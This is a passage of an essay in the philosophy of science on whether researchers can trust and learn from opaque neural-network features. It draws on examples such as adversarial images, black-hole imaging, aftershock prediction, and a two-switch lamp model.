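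Researchers also have to intervene on the phenomenon itself, as biologists do when they change the DNA in living cells, and not just on the network's input.

### Is a theory of artefacts possible?

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, extend Buckner's proposal to what they call strange errors. An error is strange if the answer would strike people as wildly wrong and they would either not notice the change that caused it or think it irrelevant. Some ordinary photographs cause strange errors, so no attacker is needed. In medicine, a program might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of some inscrutable pattern in the scan.

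Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that an error count is not enough to decide how far to trust a model. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a program in 990. Doctors know roughly what kinds of mistake a colleague makes, but the program's ten errors could be of a kind nobody would anticipate. A theory of the patterns that cause strange errors would help people prepare for them. They conclude that we cannot expect anyone to foresee what these errors will be, or how serious they will be, until someone develops such a theory.

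Buckner (2021) argues that an answer that seems wildly wrong to people might still be right, even when a network gives it for an adversarial example. In the preprint he had pointed out that these images are usually artificial, so there may be no fact about what they "really" show. That is reasonable for images that look like static, but not for the altered panda, which is still a photograph of a panda. The network may have detected a real pattern in that image and still have given the wrong answer.

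HLRS's *The strangest error*, an unsigned blog post, raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that a theory of artefacts would have to predict which artefacts will occur without anyone running the network. Such a theory would amount to a justified general principle of induction, so it is impossible if Goodman's riddle has no solution.

Scientists can predict artefacts without solving Goodman's riddle of induction. Lens makers can predict flare, and engineers can predict checkerboard patterns, using theories that depend on induction, as all of science does. Buckner's tests also don't require predicting artefacts before running any networks, since triangulation involves training many networks and comparing them.

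The objection is stronger against the hope of a complete theory. A new design or a new kind of data could always produce artefacts nobody has seen, and a feature could pass every test so far and then fail, as "grue" would at time t. A partial theory would still be useful. Radiologists learn to recognise the common artefacts of their scanners and what causes each one, even though a new scanner may produce others.

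## Whether science needs to understand the features it uses

Suppose a feature has passed every test anyone can think of. It predicts well at new hospitals, independent methods detect it, and it is not an artifact of the camera, but nobody can say what it is. Whether scientists may use it depends partly on their purpose, because a feature has to meet fewer requirements to predict who will fall ill than to explain why.

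### What an opaque model hides

A model is opaque when its users cannot follow how it works. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that anyone with access to a neural network can inspect every weight. But people usually cannot tell what the weights mean. In a formula that predicts a child's height from the parents' heights, each number measures how much one parent's height matters. A weight deep inside a network has no known meaning of this kind.

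*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. Non-human features raise the second problem. Like a deep network, a climate simulation performs more steps than anyone could check, but the scientists who wrote it know which variable stands for air pressure.

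### Trusting predictions

People often trust instruments they do not understand. A parent can rely on a thermometer without knowing any physics, because thermometers have a good record. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) argues that people are similarly justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output, without having to show how the algorithm works inside. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. In Durán (2025), this evidence includes formal methods and performance measures, and it covers how people specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm, so a high test score alone would not be enough.

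However, a good record supports trust only in similar cases. The COVID-19 detectors had a good record on X-rays from their own sources, then lost half of their performance in Spanish hospitals. A reliabilist can correctly answer that they were never reliable there, but users need to know in advance where reliability ends, and understanding helps with this. Someone who knows that a thermometer contains mercury can predict that it will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Nobody can make that kind of prediction about a feature they cannot identify.

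### Pictures of black holes

Doboszewski and Elder examine trust in opaque methods through a hard case, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world so that they act like one telescope the size of the Earth. The telescopes sample only a small part of the incoming signal, so very different images fit the same data. Imaging programs fill the gaps with assumptions, for instance that the image is smooth, and nobody can check the result by observing the black hole up close.

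Machine learning is attractive here because the analysis is slow. The famous image published in 2019 used data from 2017, and images published in 2024 and 2025 used data from 2018 and 2021. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust a fast but opaque program under certain conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
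3. They test and use the program where other methods have already given results.
4. If they go beyond that territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

None of these conditions requires anyone to look inside the program.

They also describe a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. Astronomers trained an opaque classifier on 1,488 asteroid trails that volunteers had marked. It then found 2,487 new candidates in the archive, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. Since nearly a third were not confirmed, much of the reliability came from people who could recognise a trail. When a classifier uses a non-human feature, researchers can make a similar check only if they have another way to learn the answer, such as a record of the patient's sex.

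PRIMO, a machine-learning method, has produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is twice as sharp as the original 2019 image. It learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how the coarse and fine parts of such images are related. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider the new image's finest details reliable, because the telescopes cannot resolve them and no independent method can confirm them. PRIMO also relied on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 image, so the two images are not independent.

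PRIMO's current version is not a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations used to train it. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no simulation passes all eleven observational tests. Six seemed to pass at first, but each failed at least one when researchers ran it for longer. Astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is too coarse. A program trained on these simulations could inherit their errors even if people understood the program well.

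This makes a good case that scientists can judge a network's reliability from outside, but finding out why a network failed is harder. In another study that Doboszewski and Elder describe, a network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and its opacity made it difficult for researchers to learn why.

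### Finding an idea and justifying it

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because of the evidence for it, and the daydream did not count for or against it. Philosophers distinguish between the context of discovery and the context of justification.

Duede argues that an opaque network can, like the daydream, suggest an idea that is then justified without it. The proof of the knot theorem doesn't rely on the network, so the network's opacity cannot weaken the proof. The mathematicians used feature attribution to find the important inputs, which could be seen as looking inside the network. Duede replies that the inputs were already known quantities, and that the important ones could have been found by trying different combinations.

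His other case concerns earthquakes. The best theory of where aftershocks occur had an AUC of 0.583, only a little better than guessing, while a network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities and found three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities were relevant. They could now build a theory from these quantities and test the theory itself, without asking whether the network had represented any of them.

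This defence works when something better justified replaces the network at the end. Duede accepts that opacity matters when the network's output is itself the finding, and gives protein folding as an example. Both his successful examples also ended with quantities scientists could already calculate. If the network had relied on something that matched no known quantity, the comparison with physical maps would have shown no match, and the geophysicists would have had an accurate forecast but no new theory.

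### The link between model and world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, which nobody finds opaque. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on the board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up segregated. This showed how individual preferences alone could segregate a city, but not why any real city was segregated, because at the time nobody had evidence that people moved for that reason.

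Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Partial: it may rely on doctors' decisions to order tests |
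| Sexual orientation, from dating photographs | Weak: it may rely on grooming and styles of photograph |

The third network predicted sexual orientation from five photographs of each person, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. Sullivan answers that the network could be using grooming, which has nothing to do with such hormones, so its accuracy is little evidence for the theory. Since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, she concludes that understanding depends on how well evidence links a network to the phenomenon it models.

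The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that the link matters, but deny that this makes opacity harmless. Comparing three equally opaque networks cannot show what would happen if one were less opaque. Researchers may also need to understand a network before they can establish the link. For example, if dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, the skin-cancer network might rely on the ruler. Their knowledge of moles supports the network only if the network relies on the mole instead.

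Räz and Beisbart also point out that nobody fully understands why networks do well on new data. The same kind of network can learn a general rule from correctly labelled pictures or memorise pictures whose labels have been shuffled at random. Good predictions may therefore depend on features unrelated to the real explanation. They accept that networks can give a weaker kind of understanding, in which people learn how things in a field are connected without learning why.

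The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In later work Sullivan writes that the inner details of a model matter less than the "higher-level abstract features" it relies on. If so, scientists can ignore most of the model's arithmetic, but they still need to know which features it relies on. Her reasons for optimism therefore apply little to a feature that nobody can identify, because scientists have nothing definite to link to the phenomenon.

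*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) questions the comparison with models like Schelling's and treats networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in observations without describing what produces them. A formula fitted to years of tide records is a model of this kind. On this view, a network can be good science without yet being an explanation.

Boge sees a problem peculiar to networks, which can find a reliable pattern before people have the concepts to explain it. Scientists usually have some concepts for a process before they model it, and the model's parts correspond to those concepts. He thinks networks could open a wider gap between discovery and explanation than any before. The cases of knots and earthquakes show that scientists can sometimes close the gap quickly, but in both they already had suitable concepts.

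### Two models of one lamp

One might hope that better tools will settle the matter. If a model predicted perfectly, and an explanation described the model perfectly, surely scientists would then know how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that they would not. They describe a chain in which each item approximates the one before it:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation of the model is faithful if it accurately describes the model. Neither property shows whether the model reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the phenomenon.

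A simple test case is a staircase lamp with one switch at the bottom of the stairs and one at the top. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Model 1 checks whether only the bottom switch is up and whether only the top switch is up, and predicts "on" if either is true. Model 2 checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are up, and predicts "on" if only the first is true.

| Bottom | Top | Model 1: only bottom up? | Model 1: only top up? | Model 2: at least one up? | Model 2: both up? | Lamp |
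|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Yes | No | Yes | No | On |
| Down | Up | No | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| Up | Up | No | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Down | Down | No | No | No | No | Off |

Both models are right every time, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart, but faithful explanations of them would describe different steps. In a common kind of wiring, two wires run between the switches, and each carries the current in one of the two cases where the lamp is on. Model 1 matches this wiring and Model 2 does not, but people can learn this only by opening the wall or using what they already know about wiring.

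The difference matters if one of the wires breaks, because the lamp then comes on in only one case. Model 1 also predicts "on" in only one case if one check is removed, but Model 2 predicts "on" in three of the four if either check is removed.

Suppose a scientist happens to have Model 1 and believes its explanation. The belief is true, but with Model 2 the scientist would have had equally perfect predictions and an equally faithful explanation, and would have believed something false. Oh and Jin conclude that the true belief is a matter of luck and does not count as knowledge.

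Real models also reach correct answers by methods that differ from how the modeled system works. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the example of lattice gas models, which represent a flowing fluid on a grid in discrete time steps. They reproduce large-scale flow, although real fluids have no grid. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without Newton's law is another example.

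Shortcuts can cause the same trouble. If staff everywhere X-ray sick patients in one position and healthy patients in another, testing a network at more hospitals won't show whether it detects the disease or the position. An X-ray of one sick patient in the position used for healthy patients would show which. Oh and Jin note that researchers would have to produce such a case on purpose, or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require some idea that position might matter. With a non-human feature, researchers may not know what to vary.

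Researchers can build the right structure into a model from the start, as some did when they gave a network two of Newton's laws of motion. Oh and Jin object that the structure then comes from the model's designers. The network can also still carry out each built-in step in its own way, so the same problem remains at a finer level of detail.

Explanations of networks can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but these suggestions need outside support. For example, a faithful explanation of a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays would list both the letters on the film and the cloudy patches in the lungs as features the network uses. Only medical knowledge shows which is worth pursuing. A suggestion becomes a serious hypothesis when it fits established theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested by experiment.

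The argument seems sound, but it also applies outside networks. Physicists know exactly what their equations compute, yet different mechanisms could still produce the same observations. Making a network transparent would therefore not establish which mechanism is the real one, though it would show scientists which experiments to try. Predictions about interventions are also more informative than predictions about undisturbed cases. For example, Model 2 would have failed if tests of the lamp models had included broken wires.

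Oh and Jin agree with Durán that a model's good track record can justify believing its predictions. They object only when people treat that record as evidence of a mechanism.

### Features that may stay out of reach

People might not understand these features yet. The philosopher Paul Humphreys took a more pessimistic view, which Ratti (2026) describes and disputes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Earlier instruments extended the human senses, but networks build their own representations, and he thought people might be unable to translate some of them into human terms.

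In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who wants to learn from brain scans may choose to measure the thickness of the cortex. A network instead passes small filters over the scan and combines the results into features that no psychiatrist chose. It may be hard to tell whether these features correspond to anything psychiatrists recognise.

The best argument for Humphreys's view is that nothing guarantees people can understand nature's patterns. Dogs cannot learn what a prime number is, and people presumably have limits too. But nobody has identified a feature that people could never learn. Ophthalmologists learned part of the sex difference in the retina in about 15 minutes, and grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that they could not define. These successes do not show that people can learn every feature, because researchers are more likely to succeed with the learnable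 ones.

Ratti replies that Humphreys focuses too much on the representations. Scientists control a tool to the extent that it meets the standards of their field and someone can explain, in the field's terms, how it reached its results. An opaque network makes its results harder to explain, but scientists still control other parts of the work, such as which data to collect.

### What else an explanation can offer

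Buckner asks what people want from explanations. If nobody can grasp a feature, an explanation that relies on it is unlikely to produce the satisfying feeling of understanding that many philosophers regard as the end point of inquiry. Buckner suggests that intelligibility to people is only one dimension of explanatory power. Science might accept less intelligibility in exchange for, for example, more precision or better integration with existing theory.

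Protein folding shows what trading understanding for accuracy could look like. Biologists' older models, based on the energy of different folds, were elegant once people understood them but limited in accuracy. The first version of AlphaFold beat the best of these models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Biologists who need an accurate structure have good reason to choose AlphaFold, though they may still learn more about why proteins fold from the older models.

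One argument for using features that scientists don't understand is that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, since people can have it about false explanations. Physicists have also long worked with quantum mechanics, which many of them find impossible to picture.

But the dimensions are not independent. Although a network can become more precise without anyone understanding it, scientists can hardly integrate a feature with theory unless they know how it relates to what the theory describes. They can do this with features people can't see, such as the ultraviolet patterns on feathers. A feature that people have no concept for is much harder to connect with anything.

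Giving up intelligibility also does not always bring lasting precision. On the densest dark matter halos, the short formula was more accurate than the network it came from.

Mathematics raises a similar question. If a program settled a famous problem in a way that taught people nothing, mathematicians would know the answer but might still lack the understanding they wanted of why it is true.

A readable proof is still easier to learn from than a feature nobody can describe. Mathematicians can check each step of the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it, and study it until they see why the theorem is true, though they may neglect to do so. The feature has no such steps to study, so it could predict correctly for decades without helping anyone understand why.
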